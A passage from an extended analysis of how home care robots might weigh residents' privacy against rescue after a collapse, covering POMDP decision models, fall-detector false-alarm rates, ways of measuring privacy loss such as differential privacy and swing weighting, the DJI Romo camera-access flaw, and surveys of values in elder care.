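That is less than the loss of 1 from going in immediately, even though 1% is twice the break-even probability. With these numbers, going in immediately is better than waiting only when the probability of danger is above 4.8%. The 0.5% threshold is therefore correct for a robot that can decide only once, but too low for one that can look again soon.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the general method for problems like this. The designer specifies:

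- the possible states (here, well, collapsed or out of the bathroom)
- the robot's actions, such as waiting, knocking, entering or calling a carer
- the probability of moving from one state to another, which depends on the action
- the observations the robot might make in each state, and how likely they are
- the cost of each action in each state

The process is "partially observable" because the robot never sees the state directly. Instead, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the belief contains everything the robot needs from the past.

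While the resident is inside, the robot's belief is a single number, b, the probability that the resident has collapsed. Each minute, the robot first raises b to b + (1 − b) × r, where r is the probability that a resident who is well will collapse during that minute. It then uses Bayes' rule to update b on whatever it observes in that minute, such as a running tap, silence or an answer to a knock.

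To choose an action, the robot adds its immediate cost to the expected cost of everything that follows:

cost of belief b = the lowest, over all actions, of [expected cost now + average cost of the beliefs that could come next]

A knock scores well in this calculation because what the robot learns from it leads to better decisions, not because it directly helps a collapsed resident. The method can also compare plans that a single threshold cannot express, such as waiting five minutes and then knocking. That plan has a loss of 0.210, almost the same as knocking immediately, so the robot would lose very little by giving the resident more time.

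A designer now also has to estimate accurately how harm grows with each minute, how quickly residents who are well leave, and how they respond to a second or third knock. Exact solutions become impractical when there are many states, so large systems use approximations.

### Utilibot, an early design

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) presented only a design for a home robot, which would always choose the action with the highest expected human wellbeing. The first version would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter in a laboratory fitted out as a home, while watching one person for signs of a medical emergency.

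The robot's decisions would pass through four modules. Two are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link. One network tracks the person's health, starting with a medical questionnaire and updating with readings from a wearable monitor that measures heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. It could estimate, for example, the probability of a stroke in someone with high blood pressure, numbness and an abnormal heart trace. The other network tracks hazards in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet kitchen floor. The third module adds the robot's possible actions and their utilities, and the fourth plans a sequence of actions.

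Utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F scores −1000 because it is fatal, and 104°F might score −800. Cloos argues that this avoids arbitrariness because biology determines what a healthy reading is. Biology fixes the two ends of the scale, but it does not determine that a high fever should score 80% as bad as death, and the robot's choices between risks depend on such numbers.

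Cloos also answers a common objection to utilitarian robots, that nobody can know an action's actual consequences in advance. In his view, utility determines which action is right, and the robot uses probabilities to try to choose that action. The first version would plan as though the robot could observe everything relevant, and a second would use a POMDP to account for faulty sensors and missing information. The robot could also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions, such as whether the person has crushing chest pain or plans to walk through the kitchen in the next 20 minutes.

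The paper never uses the word "privacy." Its scale measures only physical health, so being seen undressed does not lower utility, and both c and the break-even probability are zero. Utilibot would therefore enter the bathroom if there were any chance that doing so would help. Cloos planned for later versions to count pleasure and pain, and eventually something close to happiness. Those versions could have counted a resident's distress at being watched, but they would still have given no weight to watching that the resident never noticed.

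The monitoring itself reduces the resident's privacy because the robot collects medical data all day and passes it to emergency services during a crisis. However, a pulse reading from behind the door could spare the resident an intrusion. Utilibot would have protected bodily privacy by reducing informational privacy, although Cloos doesn't describe it that way. It would also have relied on the resident wearing the monitor. One of Fleming and Brayne's participants spent a night on the floor because she had taken off her alarm pendant to go to bed and could not reach it.

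### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

A robot could use a fall detector instead of guessing from the time. *Wearable Fall Detection System with Real-Time Localization and Notification Capabilities*, a 2025 paper, reports that in tests on fifteen people, the device caught 97.9% of falls (its sensitivity) and correctly ignored 99.9% of other events (its specificity).

Neither is enough to work out how many alarms are real, because that also depends on how rare falls are. Falls are common in laboratory tests. For example, *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a prototype with a perfect score on 105 staged actions, 35 of which were falls. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*, by contrast, followed people through 2,070 days of ordinary life. The phones analysed 14.9 million five-second clips, and the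 participants reported 37 falls, so about one clip in 400,000 contained a fall.

If a detector with the wearable's test scores had judged those clips one by one, it would have caught 36 of the 37 falls. It would also have raised about 14,900 false alarms, or seven per person per day, and only one alarm in about 400 would have been real. The phone system raised at most 45 false alarms, which means its specificity was above 99.999%. But it missed ten falls, six of them because the impact was too small or nobody was carrying the phone.

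Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, found that systems developed on simulated falls perform poorly on real ones. The share of alarms that are correct matters most to a person behind a door, but developers still rarely publish it. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors*, a 2026 review of detectors for people with neurodegenerative diseases, found that more than half of the studies reported sensitivity or specificity, but only one reported this share.

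*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) tested ceiling-mounted depth cameras in the rooms of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions in a Japanese care home. Researchers reviewed 6,272 hours of video and found 74 falls. The detector caught 39 of them (53%), while staff recorded only 21, even though they could respond to loud noises and ask residents. After a software update, the detector caught 68% of falls, but the residents were different, so the update may not explain the improvement. About 45% of its alerts were real falls, and 42% after the update.

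Those are good results for a detector in daily use, but the residents fell on average once every three and a half days. If someone fell only once a year and false alerts continued at the same rate, there would be about 66 false alerts a year, and fewer than 1% of all alerts would be real. This estimate is pessimistic, because a steadier person might trigger fewer false alerts.

In *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025) gave 181 people living at home in and around Berlin motion sensors and a necklace that detected falls. In a year the system produced 1,897 alarms, of which 22 (1%) were emergencies that needed help. Excluding tests and technical messages, the share was about 2%. Half of all the alarms were accidental. Another 14 came from unusual patterns in the sensor data, and none of those were serious. The robot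 has the same kind of evidence when a bathroom visit runs long.

Alarms that people mostly trigger themselves are false less often, but most still are. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, a Czech study of 216 people, counted 4,409 alarms, nearly all from a button. The monitoring centre needed to intervene in 16.6% of them.

It is also uncertain how much fall detection helps. Zoellick and colleagues found no significant difference in emergency contacts or hospital stays between their participants and similar people without the system. But the study included only 22 real emergencies, so it was unlikely to show a benefit from faster rescue. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of hospitals and care homes, found no confirmed reduction in falls or injuries. Those outcomes are a harsh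 test for a device that mostly responds after a fall, and they don't include time spent on the floor.

### Who pays for the false alarms

A robot with a low break-even probability will inevitably make needless intrusions. If it goes in when the probability of danger is 0.5%, it will find the person well 199 times out of 200 on average. If c and H are right, these intrusions are justified, since one rescue worth 200 units of utility outweighs 199 intrusions that lose 1 unit each.

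The resident may feel differently. With a prior of 1 in 17,000 per visit and six bathroom visits a day, a robot that went in when the probability of an emergency reached 0.5% would walk in on a well person about 26 times a year and find a real emergency about once every eight years. Many residents would therefore lose their privacy about every two weeks and never benefit. If the robot knocked first at the same threshold, and a well resident answered 90% of the time, it would walk in on them fewer than three times a year.

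A false alarm from the robot may bring a camera into the bathroom, while one from a necklace usually leads to a phone call. The arithmetic above also assumes that the twentieth intrusion does as much harm as the first, and that people put up with all of them. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* reports that false alarms make both users and caregivers distrust a detector. If a resident reacts by switching the robot off, it can't prevent harm in the next emergency, and a threshold calculated one visit at a time leaves out that loss.

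## Measuring the loss of privacy

So far c, the loss of privacy from going in, has been an invented number, set at 8 in the first worked example and 1 in most of the later ones. A designer who wants a better figure can set a fixed penalty for each forbidden act, score the information the robot gathers, limit what outsiders can learn from published data, or ask people for a price. Each method measures something different, and researchers developed the last three for databases and shops rather than for a robot deciding whether to enter a bathroom.

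### A fixed penalty for each forbidden act

The simplest method is to list acts and assign a number to each. Ramanayake and Nallur, for example, assign a penalty of −0.7 to disobeying an instruction. The list is easy to check, and the robot does not have to predict what it will see.

When penalties come from a list of acts, the penalty depends only on which act the robot performs, not on how long it stays or what it sees. Acts missing from the list carry no penalty. For example, if the list contains only "going into a room after being told not to", a robot that stays in the hall and reads the resident's heartbeat through the wall receives no penalty.

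The designer could measure the loss of privacy more accurately by using a longer list of utility penalties, such as 2 for entering a room with the camera off, 8 for entering with it on, and 20 for keeping the recording. But adding up separate penalties assumes that each piece of information does the same harm whatever else the robot knows, and pieces of information often reveal more together than separately.

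### Charging for information

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, deal with that problem for web search. A search engine gives better results if it knows things about the user, such as their location or past searches, and each of these also costs the user some privacy. For any set A of such facts, they compute

F(A) = U(A) − λ × C(A)

and look for the set with the highest F. U is the benefit, C is the privacy cost, and λ is the exchange rate between them.

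U measures, in bits, how much the facts reduce uncertainty about which page the user wants. Each additional fact usually adds less, because the facts overlap. For example, someone's city adds nothing once the search engine has their postcode.

C has two parts. The first is a fixed amount for the sensitivity of each fact, much like the list of penalties. The second is identifiability, the chance that an adversary who knows the facts could correctly guess who the user is. Identifiability can rise by more with each new fact. Suppose the user is one of eight equally likely people, and each new fact halves the group. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to 1, so each fact raises it by twice as much as the one before. Krause and Horvitz give the example of learning someone's gender, which hardly matters if they could be any of a billion people but identifies them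 if only a man and a woman are left.

When each added fact brings less benefit and a greater loss of privacy than the last, it is usually better to collect only a few well-chosen facts. Krause and Horvitz studied the search records of 9,523 volunteers and found that a small amount of personal information gave most of the benefit. With 31 possible facts, there were over two billion sets to compare, so they used a method that guarantees only about a third of the best possible score. A robot with five sensors has just 32 combinations and could check them all.

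In a survey of people at Microsoft that received 1,451 responses, participants rated the sensitivity of each fact from 1 (not very sensitive) to 5 (highly sensitive). They also said how much better the search engine would have to be before they would share something at each level, with options from a 25% improvement to a fourfold speed-up, or "never". The answers put sensitivity and search quality on one scale. Participants rated an interest in health as more sensitive than an interest in news, and storing even the topics of the pages they visited as more sensitive than sharing their city or year of birth.

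This model would need two changes before a care robot could use it. The first is needed because the robot already knows who lives in the house, so identifiability is at its maximum whatever the robot does, and only the fixed charges would affect its choice. As a remedy, Krause and Horvitz mention replacing the person's identity with a sensitive fact about them. For the resident, that could be whether she has dementia. A stranger could infer little about this from one recording of her looking for her glasses, but might be able to tell from fifty.

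Second, bits are a poor measure of benefit when emergencies are rare. If the probability of a collapse is 1%, the robot's uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect sensor would have a benefit of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the probability were 50%. The designer should instead measure the benefit by the harm averted, as in the calculation for knocking.

The survey numbers would not transfer either, because participants rated a low-risk case in which the search engine used the information for one query and then discarded it. They did not rate the loss of privacy from being seen in the bath.

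### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about released data, such as a statistic that a robot's manufacturer publishes from the records of many homes. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced it in 2006. The publisher adds random noise to the result so nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's record contributed to it.

Take two databases that are identical except that one includes the resident's record. A method of release is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results,

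P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

and the same holds with the two databases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) therefore limits the likelihood ratio. If ε is 0.1, an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the database included her could become at most 52.5% sure from the published result. At an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and at 5 it is over 99%. The limit applies whatever else the outsider knows. It also adds up over time, so thirty daily releases at 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 3.

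Differential privacy precisely limits one kind of privacy loss, but it does not help the robot decide whether to open the door. A robot that films the resident in the bath and releases nothing has an ε of zero, because ε does not measure the loss of privacy from being watched. Differential privacy also does not protect the resident from employees or hackers who can see the original records.

Differential privacy also hides what a rescuer needs to know. Suppose the designer applied the same limit, with an ε of 1, to the robot's alarm to hide whether the resident had collapsed. The alarm could then be at most 2.7 times as likely after a collapse as on an ordinary visit, so hearing it would raise a carer's estimate of the danger from 0.5% to only about 1.3%. By comparison, the thud in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 50. A useful alarm about one person has to reveal something about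 that person, so differential privacy is better suited to the statistics a company compiles later.

### Asking for a price

Economists often measure how much people value something by what they would pay for it. If residents said how much they would pay for privacy and for a faster rescue, the designer could compare the two in money.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested whether such prices are stable. They offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card held $10 and was anonymous, while the other held $12 but would let the researchers link the shopper's name to her purchases. Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, and others chose between the two.

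| Starting position | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already had the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| No card, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| No card, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Already had the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to choose it as those who started without it, even though everyone in the table had the same two options and could swap without effort. If people had a settled price for the privacy of their purchases, the four percentages should have been about the same. The order in which the options were described had a weaker effect, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a separate check, 95.7% chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer.

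Economists distinguish the least money someone would accept to give something up from the most they would pay to get it. The two amounts often differ, but Acquisti and colleagues found an unusually large gap for privacy. If a company ships its robots with the camera on and charges a little extra for a camera-free mode, it might conclude that hardly anyone minds being filmed. If it ships them with the camera off and offers a small discount for turning it on, it might conclude that half its customers mind being filmed.

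People's choices also depend on whether they have to think about the consequences. In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, an experiment on data sharing, people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy gave their data away for small bonuses when they could avoid seeing how this affected their privacy. A resident who clicks through a robot's set-up menu may similarly give up privacy without looking at the consequences.

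One way to choose between conflicting prices is to ask who has the privacy now. The resident behind the bathroom door has it and the robot would take it away, so the amount she would accept to give it up seems the better guide. That amount is usually the higher one. But some people refuse any offer, and the marketing professor Shane Frederick suggested to Acquisti and colleagues that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale. If he is right, people who name very high prices are partly objecting to the question.

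A designer may not need one stable figure, though. With H at 200, tripling c from 1 to 3 raises the break-even probability from 0.5% to 1.5%. Under the earlier assumptions about bathroom visits, this would delay the robot's entry by about two minutes with the bell curve and about five minutes with the long-tailed one. The designer can run the model over all plausible values of c and focus only on cases where the robot's choice changes in a way that matters.

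The gift cards also covered only purchase records. Acquisti and colleagues themselves cite being glimpsed naked as a loss that is hard to quantify.

### Judging a flow of information by its setting

Schulz and colleagues summarise contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, as a flow of information that is appropriate to its context. The theory does not treat privacy as an amount that a person has more or less of. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and the terms on which the information passes. A nurse who tells a doctor about a resident's fall follows the norms of health care, but would break them by selling the same information to an insurer.

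A cost function can represent some of this, but it has to assign a penalty to each whole flow, meaning the combination of information, recipient and terms. Suppose the resident's nurse may see her body but not her bank letters, and her son may see the letters but not her body. A model that adds one penalty for the kind of information to another for the recipient cannot capture this. The two acceptable flows and the two unacceptable ones each involve the body, the letters, the nurse and the son, so both pairs always have the same total penalty. The designer can avoid this problem by giving each combination its own number. Five kinds of information, six recipients and four sets of terms would need 120 numbers, which is tedious but possible.

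The function needs these terms because people care about them separately. According to *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people are reluctant to share data that a company may sell on, and neither the larger number of recipients nor any added risk explains their reluctance. A model that counted only recipients and risks would leave it out.

Norms also change in an emergency. Few people would blame a neighbour who broke down the door after hearing a cry for help. A cost function can allow for this by using the earlier version of the break-even formula, in which a resident who has collapsed loses no privacy by being found.

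In a utility model, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite loss of privacy, and this difference from contextual integrity is harder to resolve. If the model counted an insurer's gain from the bathroom recordings, and that gain were large enough, the robot would hand them over. Contextual integrity also allows new flows of information, but only if they serve the purposes of the setting, which include the resident's health but not an insurer's profit. A designer could leave such gains out of the model, or set a limit on the loss of privacy that no benefit can override. Krause and Horvitz describe a version of their model with such a limit.

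### Choosing a less intrusive sensor

In all these methods, the loss of privacy depends on what the robot can sense, which the designer can change. The table uses Schulz and colleagues' account of the sensors a home robot might carry.

| Sensor | What it can show about danger | What the resident may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Posture, injuries, whether she responds | A detailed view of her body and everything around her |
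| Depth camera, which measures distances | Posture, a body on the floor | The outline of her body and her movements |
| Thermal camera | A warm body and its temperature | Her outline, even in the dark |
| Radar | Breathing, heartbeat and movement, even through a wall | Health data, perhaps without her knowing |
| Microphone | A thud, a cry, running water | Conversations and the sounds of using the toilet |

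Suppose the loss of privacy is 1 when the robot enters with a colour camera and 0.3 when it enters with only a depth camera. Suppose also that the depth camera recognises 60% of emergencies, roughly the share of falls that Kamo and colleagues' depth cameras detected. With H at 200, checking with the depth camera is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above 0.3 / (0.6 × 200), or 0.25%, which is half the threshold for the colour camera. Above about 0.9%, the colour camera is the better choice because the emergencies the depth camera would miss outweigh the extra intrusion. A robot with both could start with the depth camera and switch to colour only if the first image was unclear.

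A sensor can alarm people less than another and still be more intrusive. Schulz and colleagues cite one study in which people did not realise what a robot could sense, such as things behind it, and another in which older adults did more to protect their privacy from a plain camera than from a mobile robot. If the designer measures the loss of privacy by how uneasy people feel, a friendly-looking robot will be assigned a smaller loss than a plain camera that collects the same images.

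That concern applies to Dori, a care robot that looks like a teddy bear. Kim, Choi and colleagues built it after holding focus groups with 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff (*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, 2022). One case they discussed resembles the bathroom dilemma. Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open for the robot to monitor him, but he does not want it to monitor him while he undresses.

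The care workers and medical staff rated whether the robot should stop filming as soon as an older person tells it to, on a scale from 1 (continue) to 7 (stop immediately). The care workers averaged 3.82 and the medical staff 5.28. Both groups put detecting falls ahead of dignity or privacy, with averages of 6.41 and 5.48 out of 7. Kim and colleagues did not ask any older people. They assumed that older adults and their families have the same goals, and based the robot's ethical settings on the care workers' answers.

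Kim and colleagues address Mr A's problem by reducing each camera image to the positions of his joints. Software finds 33 points on the body, and the robot uses 17 of them to work out his posture. A sudden change in the angle of the hips suggests a fall. The robot can then record that a fall happened without storing a picture. They demonstrated this on one sudden fall and did not report how often the method would miss real falls.

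A stick figure reveals much less than a photograph to anyone who looks at the records, but it can still show when Mr A sits on the toilet and for how long. The robot also needs an ordinary colour image to find his joints, so the camera still points at him while he undresses. Someone who thinks the harm lies in other people seeing the picture would assign the stick figure a small loss of privacy, but someone who thinks it lies in having a camera in the room might assign it the same loss as a photograph.

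If the user says "do not follow" or "turn off the camera", Dori explains why it is monitoring and asks again. If the user refuses a second time, Dori turns the camera off, although it may ask up to three times during some care tasks. Asking again catches misunderstandings, but an older person who has to keep saying no may give in, and the robot would then record consent and no loss of privacy.

### Storage, recipients and breaches

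How data is used after a robot collects it can matter more than the observation itself. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, list five factors: the amount of information, its type, how fast it travels, how long it is kept and who receives it. They imagine a seven-year-old whose parents buy a robot to help with his reading. A larger company later takes over the manufacturer, and when he is 30 it uses the old records to advertise learning products for his new baby.

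The law may treat identical recordings differently. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their data. Sedenberg and colleagues point out that it does not cover data from a robot that a family buys for itself.

Storage adds the risk of a breach to the privacy cost. If q is the probability that the data leaks while someone is keeping it, and B is the harm that a leak would do, the total becomes

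c = cost of being observed + q × B

Suppose being observed lowers utility by 1, a leak would lower it by 100, and the chance of a leak is 1% a year. The risk of a leak adds only 0.003 to the loss if the company deletes the recording after a day, but 9.6 if it keeps the recording for ten years. With H at 200, keeping it for ten years instead of a day raises the break-even probability from 0.5% to 5.3%. The robot then goes in after about 25 minutes instead of 21 with the bell curve, or 38 instead of 26 with the long-tailed one. A resident who has collapsed would wait longer because of the company's storage policy, and the obvious remedy is to stop keeping the recordings.

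But deletion does not protect a live camera. The DJI Romo is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone. In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own with a video game controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated with DJI's servers, and found that his login also worked for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones, see floor plans of the homes and tell roughly where the robots were from their internet addresses.

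The encryption was sound, but as Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*, the servers checked that a user was genuine without restricting that user to their own device. Owners could not have fixed this by choosing a different password. Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, instead of exploiting them. DJI told Popular Science that it had already found the fault in an internal review in late January and had released fixes on 8 and 10 February. According to TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums*, some weaknesses remained after the updates, including a way to stream video without the security PIN.

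In July 2026, Mirchandani reported in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* that a similar flaw in another company's cloud service could expose the cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords of millions of devices.

The Romo case is a useful test of the methods. A list of forbidden acts would record no loss, since none of the robots disobeyed its owner. Epsilon would not measure the loss either, because DJI had not published any data. Nissenbaum's view would count it, because live video from a home went to a stranger who should never have had it. The formula with q and B includes the risk, but only if the designer has a sensible figure for q. A clean record is weak evidence that q is low, since a flaw can go unnoticed until someone happens to find it. The risks to different homes are also not independent, because a single server fault opened all of them at once.

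Processing data on the robot reduces exposure. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* gives the example of Matic, a vacuum whose maker says it processes data on the device, except for remote use and customer support. But a privacy policy describes what a company intends to do, and does not prevent security flaws. If an attacker can switch on Dori's camera remotely, using joint positions in place of images does not protect anyone. A robot that has only a depth sensor cannot send a colour picture, whatever goes wrong with the server.

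### People who never chose the settings

The robot's sensors can also pick up visitors and care workers. Sedenberg and colleagues note that friends and relatives may arrive without knowing how much a home robot records. In a care home, the robot also passes other residents in shared rooms. Focus groups described on the HRI Value Compass, a website on values in human-robot interaction, doubted whether nursing home patients can always give informed consent, even to a robot meant for them.

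A privacy cost based only on the resident's preferences ignores all these people. The designer can add a separate cost for each person in range, and this sometimes changes the decision a great deal. Suppose a care worker has gone into the bathroom to help the resident wash. The privacy cost of going in is now 1 for each of them, or 2 in total. Going in also averts much less harm, because help is already there, so H might fall from 200 to 10. The break-even probability then rises from 0.5% to 20%, so the robot should stay outside in many cases where it would have checked on someone who was alone.

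The robot usually cannot know what a visitor would want. If it asks at the door, Acquisti and colleagues' results suggest that the answer will depend on whether the camera is already running. If the camera is off at first, visitors have privacy to keep, and the robot needs their agreement to turn it on.

Care workers have less freedom than visitors to refuse being filmed, because a visitor can leave but a carer who objects may have to give up the shift. The robot may also film carers every working day. Their employer might use recordings made for the resident's safety to check how fast they work, which is a different flow of information from the one the resident agreed to. In Kim and colleagues' study, care workers helped decide how much privacy an older person should have from the robot, but none of the published questions covered how they felt about being filmed themselves.

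## Where the weights come from

In a real home, someone, such as the resident, her family, the care home or the manufacturer, has to assign utility values to an intrusion and a late rescue. Whoever does this needs a question that people can answer. The answer to the obvious question, "How important is privacy to you compared with safety?", can't be used as a weight.

### Why "three times as important" means nothing by itself

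Multi-attribute utility theory is the standard account of how to combine several values into one utility. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In its simplest version, the weighted sum, the designer scores each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each value before applying the weights. A weight therefore measures how much it matters to go from the worst level of a value to the best, and it has no meaning until the designer defines those levels.

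Suppose the range for safety runs from an hour on the floor to no time on the floor, and the range for privacy runs from the robot coming in with its camera on to nobody coming in. Suppose also that the weights are 3 for safety and 1 for privacy. An hour on the floor is then as bad as three intrusions, so if the harm grows evenly with time, one intrusion is as bad as 20 minutes on the floor.

A colleague then points out that some people lie on the floor for six hours, and extends the range to include them without changing the weights. Now six hours on the floor is as bad as three intrusions, so one intrusion is as bad as two hours. The robot would leave a resident on the floor for almost two more hours to avoid walking in on her, even if it knew she had collapsed. "Safety matters three times as much as privacy" would describe its settings both before and after the change. To keep the original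 trade-off, the colleague would have had to raise the ratio from 3 to 18.

The bathroom simulation has a similar problem. Giving autonomy and wellbeing equal weight meant that ignoring one instruction was as bad as the greatest loss of wellbeing the formula allowed. Few people who say the two values matter equally would mean that.

Weights already in a program are also easy to misread. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) examined code that steers a robot around people in corridors. The term for keeping to a steady and readable course had a weight of −11.0, and the term for progress towards the goal had one of 2.0. Landuyt concluded that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. That only follows if both terms vary by the same amount. If the first varied by 0.1 from one route to another and the second by 1, efficiency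 would have nearly twice as much influence. Landuyt also criticised the programmers for fixing a trade-off between values in the source code, where a care home could not adjust it, and this criticism holds whether or not the 5.5 figure is right.

### Swing weighting at the bathroom door

Swing weighting is an elicitation method, which means it obtains people's weights from their answers or choices. It avoids the problem by including the ranges in the question. The designer first chooses the values at stake and the worst and best level of each.

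| Value | Worst level | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue after a collapse | Found after two hours | Found at once |
| Not being seen | Filmed undressed by the robot | Nobody sees her |
| Records | Robot keeps its data for a year | Robot keeps nothing |

The rest is a conversation with the resident:

1. She imagines the worst level of everything. She has collapsed and waited two hours, the robot has filmed her undressed, and the data will stay on file for a year.
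2. The designer asks which of the three she would change to its best level if she could change only one. She picks the rescue, which gets 100 points.
3. The designer asks which she would change next, and how much that is worth compared with the first. She gives 10 points to not being seen and 5 to the records.
4. Dividing by the total of 115 gives weights of 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.
5. The designer turns the points back into a choice and asks whether she agrees with it.

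The last step often changes the answer. If the robot deletes its data, going in loses her 10 points and finding her at once saves 100, so the break-even probability is 10%. She has in effect said that ten needless intrusions are as bad as lying on the floor for two hours. Hearing this, she might reply that she would put up with 50 intrusions to avoid it. Not being seen is then worth 2 points, and the break-even probability falls to 2%. With the long-tailed curve for bathroom visits, the robot would go in after about 33 minutes instead of 42.

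This check is especially useful because the weights that matter here are so small. The 0.5% threshold in most of the earlier examples corresponds to half a point out of 100. Probably no one has a clear sense of the difference between half a point and two points, yet that difference changes the threshold by a factor of four. A number of intrusions is easier to picture. Still, her answers may be as unstable as the prices in the gift-card experiment, so the designer should ask in several ways and see how far the results differ.

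### When it is legitimate to add the scores

Adding scores is justified only if the resident's preferences meet a condition called additive independence. This means that her preference between two uncertain options depends only on how likely each level of each value is, not on which levels occur together.

It is easy to think of a case where this fails. Suppose the resident wears an alarm that brings help equally fast whatever the robot does, and consider two occasions, one on which she is well and one on which she has collapsed. Robot A comes in only when she has collapsed. Robot B comes in only when she is well. With a loss of 100 for a collapse and 10 for being seen, the average utilities are:

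- Robot A: (0 − 110) / 2 = −55
- Robot B: (−10 − 100) / 2 = −55

With both robots she collapses once and is seen once, so a model that adds the scores rates them equally. But she may much prefer robot A, because she hates being interrupted in the bath and would be glad of company after collapsing.

The designer can fix this by giving the combination of collapsing and being seen its own utility value. If being seen carries no penalty once she has collapsed, robot A's average rises to −50. The same correction hardly changes the break-even probability in the original problem, where the robot's entry brings the rescue.

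The failure is more serious for records. If the robot comes in with its camera off, its data contains no pictures of her, and she may not care how long it keeps the data. A model that adds the scores still subtracts the full 5 points. The robot would then wait until the chance of an emergency reached 5% before coming in, even though she would barely mind the intrusion.

### What people say when researchers ask

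Most research on values in elder care gives no ranges, so a designer cannot take weights from it directly. It does show which values people recognise and where they would set limits.

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who cared for an older person, and some of paid carers. They discussed four stories about people who live with a robot. In one, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but he refuses.

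Participants tended to put autonomy ahead of the other values, except in some cases where safety was at risk, such as Louis's falls. In every group, most people felt the robot should call for help even against his wishes, though many would give him time to get up first. One paid carer suggested ten minutes, but the groups did not agree on exactly when the robot should stop waiting. Louis could choose whom the robot contacted and, within narrow limits, how soon, but he could not turn the alerts off.

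A single set of weights can produce this pattern, even though the participants may seem to have changed their priorities halfway through. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for overriding Louis, 2 for leaving him on the floor for five minutes, and 100 for leaving him there for two hours. It would then respect his autonomy if the wait were short and override him if it were long. "Autonomy comes first, except when serious harm is likely" could describe ordinary trade-offs like these. It could also mean that people would impose a limit that no preference can override, and we cannot tell which from focus groups.

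Counting how often people mention a value is an even less reliable guide. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would take nursing home residents to therapy. They spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders, and identified 22 values. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower. Yet all the groups agreed that a resident's refusal to go to therapy should stand, although everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. People may say little about autonomy because they take it for granted, and more about competence because they doubt the robot's.

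In the interviews, one resident was happy for the robot to knock, come in and explain why it was there, but another said that it should not enter without permission. A caregiver said that safety had to come first when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone, because some of them could not judge the danger.

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems asked more specific questions in a survey they announced on the robotics news site Robohub (*Survey*, 2016). They wrote that if the answers varied widely, users might need to tune their robots a lot. The survey tells a story about an elderly woman called Annie who refuses to take her medicine. Respondents saw six things the robot could do that affect her privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list she cannot change. They also saw six that affect her autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving her the medicine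 by force. For each of eight illnesses she might develop without the medicine, from slightly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia, respondents chose the actions they would permit.

Vanderelst and Willems kept the answers of 223 people in the United States, with a median age of 34. Respondents ranked the actions by how much they violate autonomy and by how much they violate privacy. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. They allowed the robot to do more when the illness was worse, as a utility model would predict. For about half of the combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. For example, they agreed that the robot should repeat its request and that it should never restrain the patient.

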